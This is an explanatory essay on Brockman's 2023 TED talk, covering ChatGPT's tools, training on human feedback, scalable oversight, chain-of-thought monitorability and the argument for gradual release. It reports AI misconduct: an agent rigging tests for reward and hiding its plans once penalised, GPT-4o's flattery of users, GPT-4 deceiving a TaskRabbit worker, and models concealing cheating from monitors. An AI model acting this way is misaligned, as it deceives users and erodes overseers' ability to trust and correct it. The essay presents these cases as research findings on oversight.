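# Greg Brockman's 2023 TED talk on ChatGPT and the case for releasing AI step by step

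## What did Brockman show at TED in April 2023?

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 18 April 2023 he gave a talk titled *The Inside Story of ChatGPT's Astonishing Potential* in Vancouver at TED, a yearly conference of short talks. He had ChatGPT perform a series of tasks live, using tools that most of its users did not yet have. He also argued that the way to make very powerful AI safe is to release it in steps and correct it along the way. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then pressed him on stage about whether OpenAI was being responsible or reckless.

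OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. That goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. Topol reports in *The TED AI Conference* that Shane Legg, who coined the term and co-founded the rival lab DeepMind, says AGI must be able to do all the cognitive tasks people can. In September 2026, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had at first expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that no such moment had come.

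ChatGPT was less than five months old when Brockman spoke. OpenAI had launched it at the end of November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, reached paying subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Nine days later the company announced plugins, which are outside services or programs that ChatGPT can call on while answering, such as a web browser or a shopping site. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, a developer writes a description of what the service does and how to call it. When a user switches the plugin on, that description is added to the text the model receives, and the model can then write a request to the service whenever the conversation calls for one. The first partners included the grocery-delivery firm Instacart and Zapier, which automates tasks across other web applications. OpenAI supplied a browser and an interpreter for running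 Python code. So a good part of what TED billed as unreleased had been public knowledge for nearly four weeks, and people on a waitlist had begun to get access.

OpenAI attributed the slow rollout to its "iterative deployment philosophy", which means releasing a series of gradually stronger AI systems to the public and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. Tools that read outside text brought new security risks, some of which OpenAI's own testers had found before the launch. Meanwhile, the signers of an open letter were calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. They included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) noted.

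Brockman spoke on Tuesday, 18 April. VOA's *Good, Bad of Artificial Intelligence Discussed at TED Conference* (2023) gives that date for the talk by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also spoke, writes in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024) that he, Yudkowsky and Brockman were in the same session. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) gives the day first as Tuesday, then as Monday.

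MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* describes the audience of almost two thousand people as a little anxious. Most raised a hand when asked whether AI excited them, and most did so again when asked whether it scared them. Brockman, who opened the session, told them that OpenAI was both excited and scared too. Several later speakers, including Yudkowsky and Marcus, took a much darker view.

### A meal, a shopping list and a tweet

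Brockman first demonstrated what he described as a tool built for an AI rather than a human, a new version of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. He asked ChatGPT to suggest a nice post-TED meal and draw a picture of it. ChatGPT described the meal in detail, then wrote a prompt for DALL-E, which produced the picture. A small pop-up named the tool in use, and users could open it to read the prompt. Brockman stressed this visibility because people can correct a machine's use of its tools only if they can see it.

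He then told ChatGPT to save the meal for later, which used another new tool, memory. Next he asked it to make a shopping list for the tasty thing from earlier and tweet it out to the TED viewers, a request he had deliberately made "a little tricky." Although the request didn't name any tools, the model worked out that the tasty thing was the saved meal, turned it into ingredients, sent those to Instacart and drafted a tweet, which went through Zapier.

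Brockman pointed out that people are used to clicking between apps and copying things from one to the next. He had replaced most of that with two sentences of English. He didn't think the older interfaces would disappear, though. The Instacart page opened with the ingredients filled in, and a shopper could still change the quantities by hand.

ChatGPT drafted the tweet and waited for Brockman to click "run" before posting it. "We're the manager," he told the audience, explaining that people can inspect the AI's work and change it. Much of the talk's argument rests on this human approval, and the tweet was an easy test of it. A tweet takes seconds to read, and a bad one would have caused some embarrassment. Whether a person can still manage the AI when the work is long or technical is a much harder problem, which Brockman raised later in the talk.

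He also stressed that the demonstration was live and that he didn't know what picture would appear. A live demonstration is better evidence than an edited one because nobody can cut out a failure. But one good run, on tasks the presenter chose, is still weak evidence about how often the same requests would go wrong for other people.

### A wrong date and a misleading graph

Brockman demonstrated the browsing tool by telling GPT-4 to fact-check an earlier answer it had got wrong. He had asked how much time passed between two blog posts, one on unsupervised learning and one on learning from human feedback, and it had answered two months. The model wrote out its reasoning as it ran a search, found a publication date, searched again, clicked through to a post and came back with citations. The correct answer was two months and one week.

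The correction is tiny, and many people would accept "two months" as a round figure, so the example better illustrates how the model checks a claim than how it catches a serious error. The first answer relied on what the model had retained from training. The browser improved the second by letting the model use dated web pages, which it linked so that a person could check them too. Brockman called this tedious work that people could do but don't want to. He also wanted to use such checks to train further models.

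The last tool was the Python interpreter. Brockman uploaded a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers from the past 30 years, with no explanation beyond the file name and column headings. ChatGPT worked out what the columns meant, for instance that one gave the number of authors. Brockman said he didn't know what to ask, so he asked for "some exploratory graphs". The model wrote code for a histogram of authors per paper, a chart of papers per year and a word cloud of titles.

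The yearly chart climbed steeply and then fell off a cliff in 2023. The cause was trivial: the year was only a few months old. Brockman objected, in a message with several exclamation marks, and asked what percentage of 2022's papers had appeared by 13 April, so that ChatGPT could make a fair projection. The calculation is a single division:

projected 2023 total = papers so far in 2023 ÷ share of 2022's papers posted by 13 April

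To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 25% of 2022's papers had appeared by 13 April, and 2023 has 10,000 so far. The projection for 2023 is then 10,000 ÷ 0.25 = 40,000. Using the calendar alone would give only about 35,400, because 13 April is day 103 of 365, or about 28% of the year. That method is cruder because it ignores the fact that a growing field publishes more later in the year.

The method assumes that papers arrive through 2023 in the same pattern as in 2022. It still works if the field grows steadily, because the early share is the same in both years when the growth rate is the same. But if AI research took off during 2023, so that the papers out by 13 April were only 20% of the year's total, the true figure would be 50,000 and the projection would be 10,000 too low. The projection also depends on the cut-off date, which Brockman gave as 13 April with an "I believe". If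 the file had actually stopped at the end of March, by which time (say) 22% of 2022's papers were out, the projection from the same 10,000 papers would be about 45,500.

Brockman, not the model, noticed that the graph was misleading. "I really wanted it to notice this thing," he said, adding that this was perhaps asking too much. By asking for 2022's share by the same date, he also gave ChatGPT most of the solution. ChatGPT wrote the code quickly and correctly, and updated the chart's title without being asked. This division of labour is attractive, but it depends on someone supervising who can tell when something is wrong. Anyone who follows AI would distrust a chart that showed the field collapsing in 2023, but a misread column that shifted every figure by a few per cent would probably have gone unnoticed.

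### The sick dog

Brockman closed with a story that he called a parable, then a vision of how people may end up using the technology. A man took his very sick dog to a vet, who advised him to wait and see. Brockman said this was a bad call and that the dog would be dead had the owner listened. The owner gave GPT-4 the blood test and the full medical records. Its reply included a warning that it was not a vet and that he needed to talk to a professional, along with some hypotheses. He took the hypotheses to a second vet, who used them to save the dog.

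Brockman did not name the owner, the vets or the illness, and he gave no source for the story, so the audience could not check it. If the story is accurate, GPT-4 produced a useful medical idea from real records at least once, but one case doesn't show how often that happens. A TED talk is unlikely to include cases in which owners pursued the wrong disease or rejected sound advice because of the model's answers.

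His conclusion also went further than the story supports. He said that a person, a medical professional and ChatGPT had together reached an outcome "that would not have happened otherwise". That may be true, but a second vet looking at the same blood test might have found the answer without a list of hypotheses, and seeking a second opinion is old advice. To find out whether ChatGPT made the difference, someone would have to compare many second opinions given with and without its suggestions. Brockman did warn that these systems are not perfect and that people should not rely on them too much.

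### What became of the tools

During the first demonstration, Brockman promised that the image tool would come to all ChatGPT users "over upcoming months". The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes.

| Shown at TED | First broad release or test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outside plugins (Instacart, Zapier) | 12 May 2023, beta for paying subscribers | Custom "GPTs" from November 2023 |
| Web browsing | 12 May 2023, beta for paying subscribers | Off from 3 July, back on 27 September, out of beta on 17 October 2023 |
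| Python interpreter | 6 July 2023, beta for paying subscribers | Renamed Advanced Data Analysis by August 2023 |
| DALL-E pictures | 16 October 2023, beta | Two a day for free users from August 2024 |
| Memory | 13 February 2024, test with a small group | Paying subscribers from 29 April 2024, except in Europe and Korea |

OpenAI released everything on the list, but people who didn't pay waited almost sixteen months for pictures, longer than "upcoming months" suggested. The gap in the browsing row is an early example of iterative deployment. OpenAI learned that the browser could reproduce the full text of a web page if a user asked for it, switched the feature off and brought it back twelve weeks later.

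In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and skills. In September 2026 it announced that it would retire GPTs, as it had the original plugins, and move people to a new format also called "plugins", which can bundle reusable instructions with connected apps. Affected business customers could no longer create new GPTs from 26 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

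In the interview with Stratechery, published the day after OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman described this approach as a stage to leave behind, calling the previous two years a "connector era". Someone had to write a link between the AI and each piece of software, the link often covered only some of what the software could do, and the AI couldn't use programs that had no such interface. He said computer use, in which the model works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard as a person does, had "really crossed the threshold" and become almost a "universal connector", though guardrails, oversight and tracking for it were still in progress. OpenAI has continued to add connectors, including plugins for Zendesk and OneNote on the day it announced Astra and for Apple's iCloud mail and calendar in late October.

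OpenAI's products also still use a looser form of the approval step from the TED tweet. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps, lets users approve important actions as it goes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* dates it to 9 July 2026. A plugin for Apple's Messages asks the user to approve the text and recipients before sending, unless the user changes that setting. In September 2026, however, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data. ChatGPT can now use the data without asking each time, and asks only before sensitive actions such as emailing it to someone. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of the health feature's users had already chosen to work that way.

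## How was human feedback supposed to make AI do what people want?

Brockman took the idea behind ChatGPT's training from Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed testing whether a person exchanging messages with a machine could tell it from a human. Nobody could write down rules for every possible reply, so Turing suggested building a "child machine" and having a teacher reward or punish it as it tried things out. "This is exactly how we train ChatGPT," Brockman told TED. In September 2026 he told Stratechery that the idea had struck him when he was learning to program because a programmer has to understand a solution before writing it, while a machine that learns might solve problems that no person understands.

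But a teacher who can't solve a problem may also be unable to mark the answer. Turing was more guarded than Brockman's retelling suggests. He thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they convey very little information on their own. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

### Predicting text, then comparing answers

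In the first training step, the model reads a vast amount of internet text and learns to predict what comes next. Brockman's slide showed a maths problem with the answer, a nine, in green, and he said that the only way to predict the nine is to solve the problem. A model can also recall the answer to a problem it has seen many times, but his claim is roughly right for new problems. By the end of this step the "child" already has most of its knowledge, whereas Turing had imagined something closer to a blank notebook.

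The second step, learning from human feedback, teaches the model what to do with those skills. The model produces several answers to a request and a person says which is better. People can't compare answers to millions of requests, so OpenAI trains a reward model, a second model that learns from the human comparisons to score answers by itself. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then:

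chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 ÷ 1.37 gives 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The scores start out roughly arbitrary. Each human choice adjusts them to make that choice more likely, and surprising choices adjust them more. In the example, a choice of A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, while a choice of B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the adjustments cancel out (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the scores settle. The method therefore records how often people prefer an answer but not why. A score gap of zero could mean that nobody cares, or that half the raters love A and the other half hate it.

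OpenAI then has the main model write many more answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the main model towards the answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that ChatGPT inherited. It includes a stage that Brockman left out of his explanation, in which contractors write good answers for the model to imitate. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

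The method's weak point is that the main model learns to score well with the reward model, which only estimates what people like. With enough training, the main model finds answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from its score when it drifted too far from its starting point. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists a related precaution, which is to keep the reward model strong enough relative to the model it trains.

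### Does feedback reinforce the whole process?

Brockman said feedback reinforces the whole process the AI used to produce an answer, which lets it infer what people want in situations where it has had no feedback. Feedback does reinforce the whole process in a sense, because rewarding an answer makes everything that led to it more likely, including any bad reasoning that happened to produce a good answer.

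A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. A teacher who marks only results will reward this method, and the pupil will go on to wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4. Marking each step would catch the mistake the first time.

OpenAI tested this difference within weeks of the talk. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on whether the final answers to maths problems were correct and another on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Each model then picked the best of many attempted solutions to competition problems. The model trained on final answers picked a correct solution for 72.4% of the problems, and the model trained on steps did so for 78.2%. Their training data also differed in other ways, which may account for some of the gap, but the result suggests that feedback on steps carries information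 that feedback on final answers leaves out. Feedback on steps is also much more expensive, because someone has to read every line.

Rewarding results can also teach an AI to cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes an agent that must add a feature to a program so that a set of automatic tests passes. The agent can build the feature or rig the tests, and either earns the reward if only the tests are checked. The researchers found that a reasoning model commonly wrote out its plan to subvert the task before doing so. Training had reinforced the model's whole process, as Brockman said, including the cheating.

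### Khan Academy's twenty hours

Brockman's best example of feedback came from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. Khan Academy's staff liked GPT-4 when OpenAI first showed it to them, but found that it didn't check students' maths. If a student made an error, such as saying that one plus one equals three, the model would carry on as if it were correct. Sal Khan, the founder, personally spent 20 hours giving feedback alongside OpenAI's team, and over a couple of months they taught the model to push back on such errors.

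This success is plausible and took little effort. It also shows why someone giving feedback has to know what to look for, since a student who believes the wrong sum would probably have rated the answer that agreed with them highly.

In April 2024, Marcus doubted that the resulting tutor, Khanmigo, was good enough to teach. He cited a scathing *Wall Street Journal* review that found errors in basic maths, and argued that students can't learn from a tutor if they don't know when to believe it. These errors are a different fault from the one Khan helped to fix, because a model can learn that it should challenge wrong answers and still be bad at telling which answers are wrong. Arithmetic is no longer much of a problem for the leading models, so this part of Marcus's case is out of date.

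A trial of a tutor similar to Khanmigo gives reason for caution about whether students learn more. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave GPT-4 to some of nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. One group used a plain chat version. Another used a tutor whose instructions included the solutions and told it to give hints instead of answers. During practice, the plain version raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The trial didn't test Khanmigo and the model is now old, but the result is a warning against judging a tutor by how well students do while using it.

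### When the thumbs went into the reward

Brockman told the audience that pressing "thumbs down" in ChatGPT was like sending up a bat signal, because it showed OpenAI's team a weak area where they should gather feedback. By his description, the click only directs the team's attention, and people who know the subject still decide what a better answer would be.

Two years later OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more directly, adding a reward signal based on them in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal,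 which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05. If their weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.12. Training then pushes the model towards flattery across all kinds of conversations.

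OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called a mistake. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and complaints that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

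Supporters of learning from release can fairly point out that the public took only days to expose a fault that OpenAI's measurements had missed. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers, the company could withdraw the model for everyone. It then promised to test for flattery before launches and give more weight to testers' judgement.

The case against seems stronger to me than the quick recovery suggests, because the fault could have been found without release. Expert testers had already sensed a problem, but user data helped to overrule them, and user ratings had helped to cause the fault. Flattery is obvious when a model praises a terrible business plan, and people shared such examples widely. Subtler flattery that users enjoyed and never complained about could last much longer, and every thumbs-up would count in its favour.

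### Toys in the closet

Brockman saw that feedback gets harder to give. He compared it to asking a child to clean their room. A parent who inspects only the floor may be teaching the child to stuff the toys in the closet. Later, talking to Anderson, he gave the example of a book summary. You have to read the whole book to know whether the summary is any good, and "no one wants to do that".

OpenAI had already tried one way round this problem. Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A rater could judge each summary without reading all the text it covered. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the final summaries six out of seven, roughly the level of a summary written by a person, and 15% five out of seven. Small errors can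 build up from one stage to the next, and a theme that runs through a whole novel may not appear in any single passage.

His more general remedy was to have AI help people check AI, as in his fact-checking demonstration. Researchers call this scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people, often with AI help, judge work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. McAleese, Pokorny, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested it on computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote descriptions of them, and OpenAI used these examples to train a model to write critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did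 alone, with fewer false alarms.

That is good evidence for AI help when the checker is roughly as able as the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the system is much stronger. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player scores about 91%, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the social deception game Mafia, and 10.0% when the task was to find a hidden flaw in code. These are extrapolations from simple games, so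 the exact percentages don't mean much for real systems. The differences between tasks matter more, because they suggest that a method that works for debate may fail for code.

Brockman gave Stratechery an example from 2026, when OpenAI used a model to improve the design of its Jalapeño chip with about a month left before a deadline. The team chose to spend the month getting more changes from the model rather than reading the ones it already had. When they later read the changes, many were ideas already on their list. Brockman defended the choice because the team had designed the whole system so that they could verify the results. That's a reasonable exception for chips, where a specification defines what the circuit must do, but no such specification exists for a good book summary or for good advice to someone who is angry.

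### Are the models still "inspectable"?

At TED, Brockman called ChatGPT's tools "very inspectable", meaning that users could read the prompts, code and search notes in his demonstrations. But when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a model that writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers, it showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) gave commercial advantage as one reason. Another was that OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't want to train the model to make that reasoning presentable.

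The safety reason for hiding a model's reasoning has experimental support. *CoT Monitoring* found that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat often went on cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. So there is a trade-off between reasoning fit to show the public and reasoning honest enough to monitor. Still, hiding the reasoning means that OpenAI, rather than the user, now does most of the inspecting.

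Monitorability is whether OpenAI itself can still tell what a model is doing and why. In November 2025, Korbak's *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* said written reasoning was useful for this because the design of current models forces them to write out their working on hard problems, and because they have difficulty leaving things out even when told to. Korbak, then at OpenAI, also listed ways this could end, including reasoning that drifts away from readable English and new designs that do the thinking in numbers instead of words. The earlier *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, called this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

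The first findings were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little ability to change their reasoning when asked, which should make it harder for them to hide things in their reasoning.

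In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that messy, jargon-filled reasoning can be a better sign than clean prose, because it suggests that training hasn't polished the text to look acceptable. Schoen also cited data from the UK's AI Security Institute on models that cheated in hacking tests. One of them was less likely than the others to mention the cheating in its reasoning.

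The issue became public in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI said it had not intended this and denied that the model was thinking in a hidden layer. It also disputed a report in The Information that a new technique for raising performance might have made the model less transparent. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) had taken that report as a sign that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. Brockman was more hopeful that week, telling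 Stratechery that OpenAI had "line of sight for things like monitorability".

OpenAI's later research supports Pachocki. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Neither measures monitorability perfectly, but together they led the researchers to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The same month, OpenAI proposed tying the pace of AI progress to monitorability.

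The causes include both of Brockman's training steps. As a model gets better at predicting text, its "perplexity", a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, falls, and OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes training on rewards, can make models better at controlling what they write. In a LessWrong post of 5 December 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered more evidence for the link with perplexity and asked every leading lab to publish how much its models can do without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI already had.

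## Why did Brockman think gradual release was safer than building in secret?

After the demonstrations, Chris Anderson asked Brockman to make the case that OpenAI had been "responsible here and not reckless". Brockman answered mostly with anecdotes, but their conversation contains an argument with five premises.

### 1. Developers can partly forecast what larger models will do

Anderson started with emergence, where a larger model turns out to have abilities that nobody directly trained it for. Brockman gave the example of a model from OpenAI's early days, which a colleague trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. OpenAI expected it to learn where commas, nouns and verbs go, but it also became a state-of-the-art tool for telling whether a review was positive or negative. This persuaded OpenAI to build bigger models and see what they could do.

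Anderson asked Brockman for an example of an ability he had not predicted, and Brockman chose addition. ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers, he said, but often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one. There are nearly 10^80 pairs of 40-digit numbers, about as many as atoms in the observable universe, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It had learned a method, but the method did not work for every length.

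How sudden such an ability looks depends partly on how it is scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right 0.9^40 = 1.5% of the time. At 95% per digit, this rises to 13%, and at 99%, to 67%. Steady progress on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the measure removes some of these jumps but not all.

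So why, Anderson asked, isn't there a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging? Brockman had just told him that OpenAI was getting good at predicting some emergent abilities, and had forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 or 10,000 times smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the details. The 10,000 refers to computing power used in training, and to a forecast of how well GPT-4 would predict the next word in a body of code. For solving coding problems, the small models had up to 1,000 times less computing power. OpenAI fitted this curve to their results:

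−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the computing power, with GPT-4's set to 1, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose fitting the curve to the small models gives α = 0.4 and k = 0.2 (invented numbers). A model with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power then scores 0.4 × 3.98 = 1.59, so its typical pass rate is exp(−1.59), or 20%. The same curve gives 37% at a hundredth, 53% at a tenth and 67% for GPT-4 itself.

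The real forecast was very accurate for the 23 problems that OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the rest. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only if every model solves a problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and leaves no curve to extend. So it can't forecast an ability that small models lack completely, which is the kind Anderson was worried about. OpenAI wrote in the report that some capabilities "remain hard to predict", such as performance on a task where bigger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

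Forecasting has not improved enough since then to settle the matter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on tasks often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions, but that predicting this accuracy is much noisier than predicting how well a model predicts text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

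Brockman called the science "early days" and saw the remaining surprises, including those that arise when AI is used in the real world, as a reason to release it in small steps. This approach works if each surprise is small enough to correct.

### 2. Nobody knows how to build in secret and get safety right first time

Brockman described the "default plan" as building something super powerful in secret, working out its safety, then pushing "go" and hoping. He said that this plan had always terrified him and that he didn't know how to execute it, though "maybe someone else does." The only other path he could see was letting "reality hit you in the face."

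OpenAI had already taken paths in between. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts how the company announced its model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version over fears of misuse. It let a few news outlets try a demo, then released a partial version, and published the whole model months later.

OpenAI also held GPT-4 back. By its account, the model finished training in August 2022. It reached the public the following March, after a delay that Brockman put at six months when he spoke to Stratechery. During that time, outside testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, one version messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get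 a CAPTCHA solved, a test meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers found this without a public release, though they never had the final version.

In April 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic took another middle path with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could prepare before others had similar tools.

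Brockman could reply that all of these are gradual releases, and that small trials miss things. OpenAI paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch, and he told Stratechery that they gave little sign that the public would want it. But he would then no longer be presenting a choice between secrecy and release. The remaining dispute would be over how many people should get a new system at each stage, and how much evidence of safety a company needs before it moves to the next one.

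### 3. Use reveals what forecasts miss

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020. The company's main fear was that people would use the model to generate misinformation and try to tip elections, but Brockman said "the number one thing" turned out to be generating Viagra spam.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives a more careful account. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. The examples include spam for "dubious medical products" and role-played racist fantasies. The post gives no counts, so it doesn't show that spam came first.

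The joke also leaves out OpenAI's precautions. GPT-3 began as a private beta with a waitlist. OpenAI reviewed what customers wanted to build, limited how much they could use the model, and focused its first detection efforts on misleading political content and malware. OpenAI may have found few cases of election meddling because the fear was exaggerated, because the precautions worked, or because it failed to spot the meddlers. Spammers have to reach many people to make money, while people running covert political campaigns try to hide, so a count of detected cases would overstate spam's share of misuse.

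A footnote in the same post contains an example that better supports Brockman's argument. OpenAI had expected propagandists to want long misleading articles, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. Real use corrected OpenAI's forecast, but this took only a pilot with a small number of customers.

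OpenAI's researchers were also still worried about propaganda. Three months before the talk, two of them and four co-authors published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) quotes their conclusion that language models "will likely transform online influence operations". In the three months to May 2024, OpenAI disrupted five covert campaigns, according to its report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), though its models didn't appear to have gained them much of an audience. Because the first recorded effects were small, OpenAI had time to practise catching the misuse it had feared.

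Anderson responded to the joke by saying that some things are much worse than Viagra spam. GPT-3 is evidence that a company can learn from misuse when the early cases do limited damage, but not that the damage will always be limited in early cases.

### 4. Waiting builds up an overhang

Anderson then asked Brockman whether he would open a hypothetical box. It very probably held something glorious, with gifts for his family and everyone else, but the small print gave a one per cent chance of "Pandora".

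"Absolutely not," Brockman said. "I think you don't do it that way." He then told a story he said he had never told before. Shortly after OpenAI began, he was at an AI conference in Puerto Rico, looking out of his hotel room at the water and people enjoying themselves. He asked himself whether he would rather have Pandora's box be five years away or 500 years away. Five might be better for him personally, but 500 would give people more time to get it right, and he felt at once that "of course you do the 500 years". He thought of his brother, who was in the military at the time and risking his life in a much more real way than people typing at computers.

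But he didn't think he had that choice. Computers keep getting faster and methods keep improving, whatever one company decides. If nobody combines them, the unused computing power and methods build up into an overhang, and AI could jump suddenly in ability once someone does. Nobody would have had time to adjust, and "who knows what kind of safety precautions you get".

This argument is weakened by the fact that release itself helps to pay for faster computers. Popular products attract investment, which buys more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power available for AI doubles every year while companies release products, but grows by only 30% a year if they wait. After five years of releases there is 2^5 = 32 times as much, reached through yearly doublings. After five years of waiting there is only 1.3^5 = about 3.7 times as much, but whoever ends the wait can use all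 of it at once. Waiting therefore produces a bigger single jump (3.7-fold rather than 2-fold), but gives safety researchers far less AI to keep up with. If computing power would double every year regardless, however, the wait ends in a 32-fold jump, and Brockman's case is much stronger. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the growth in computing power AI products cause.

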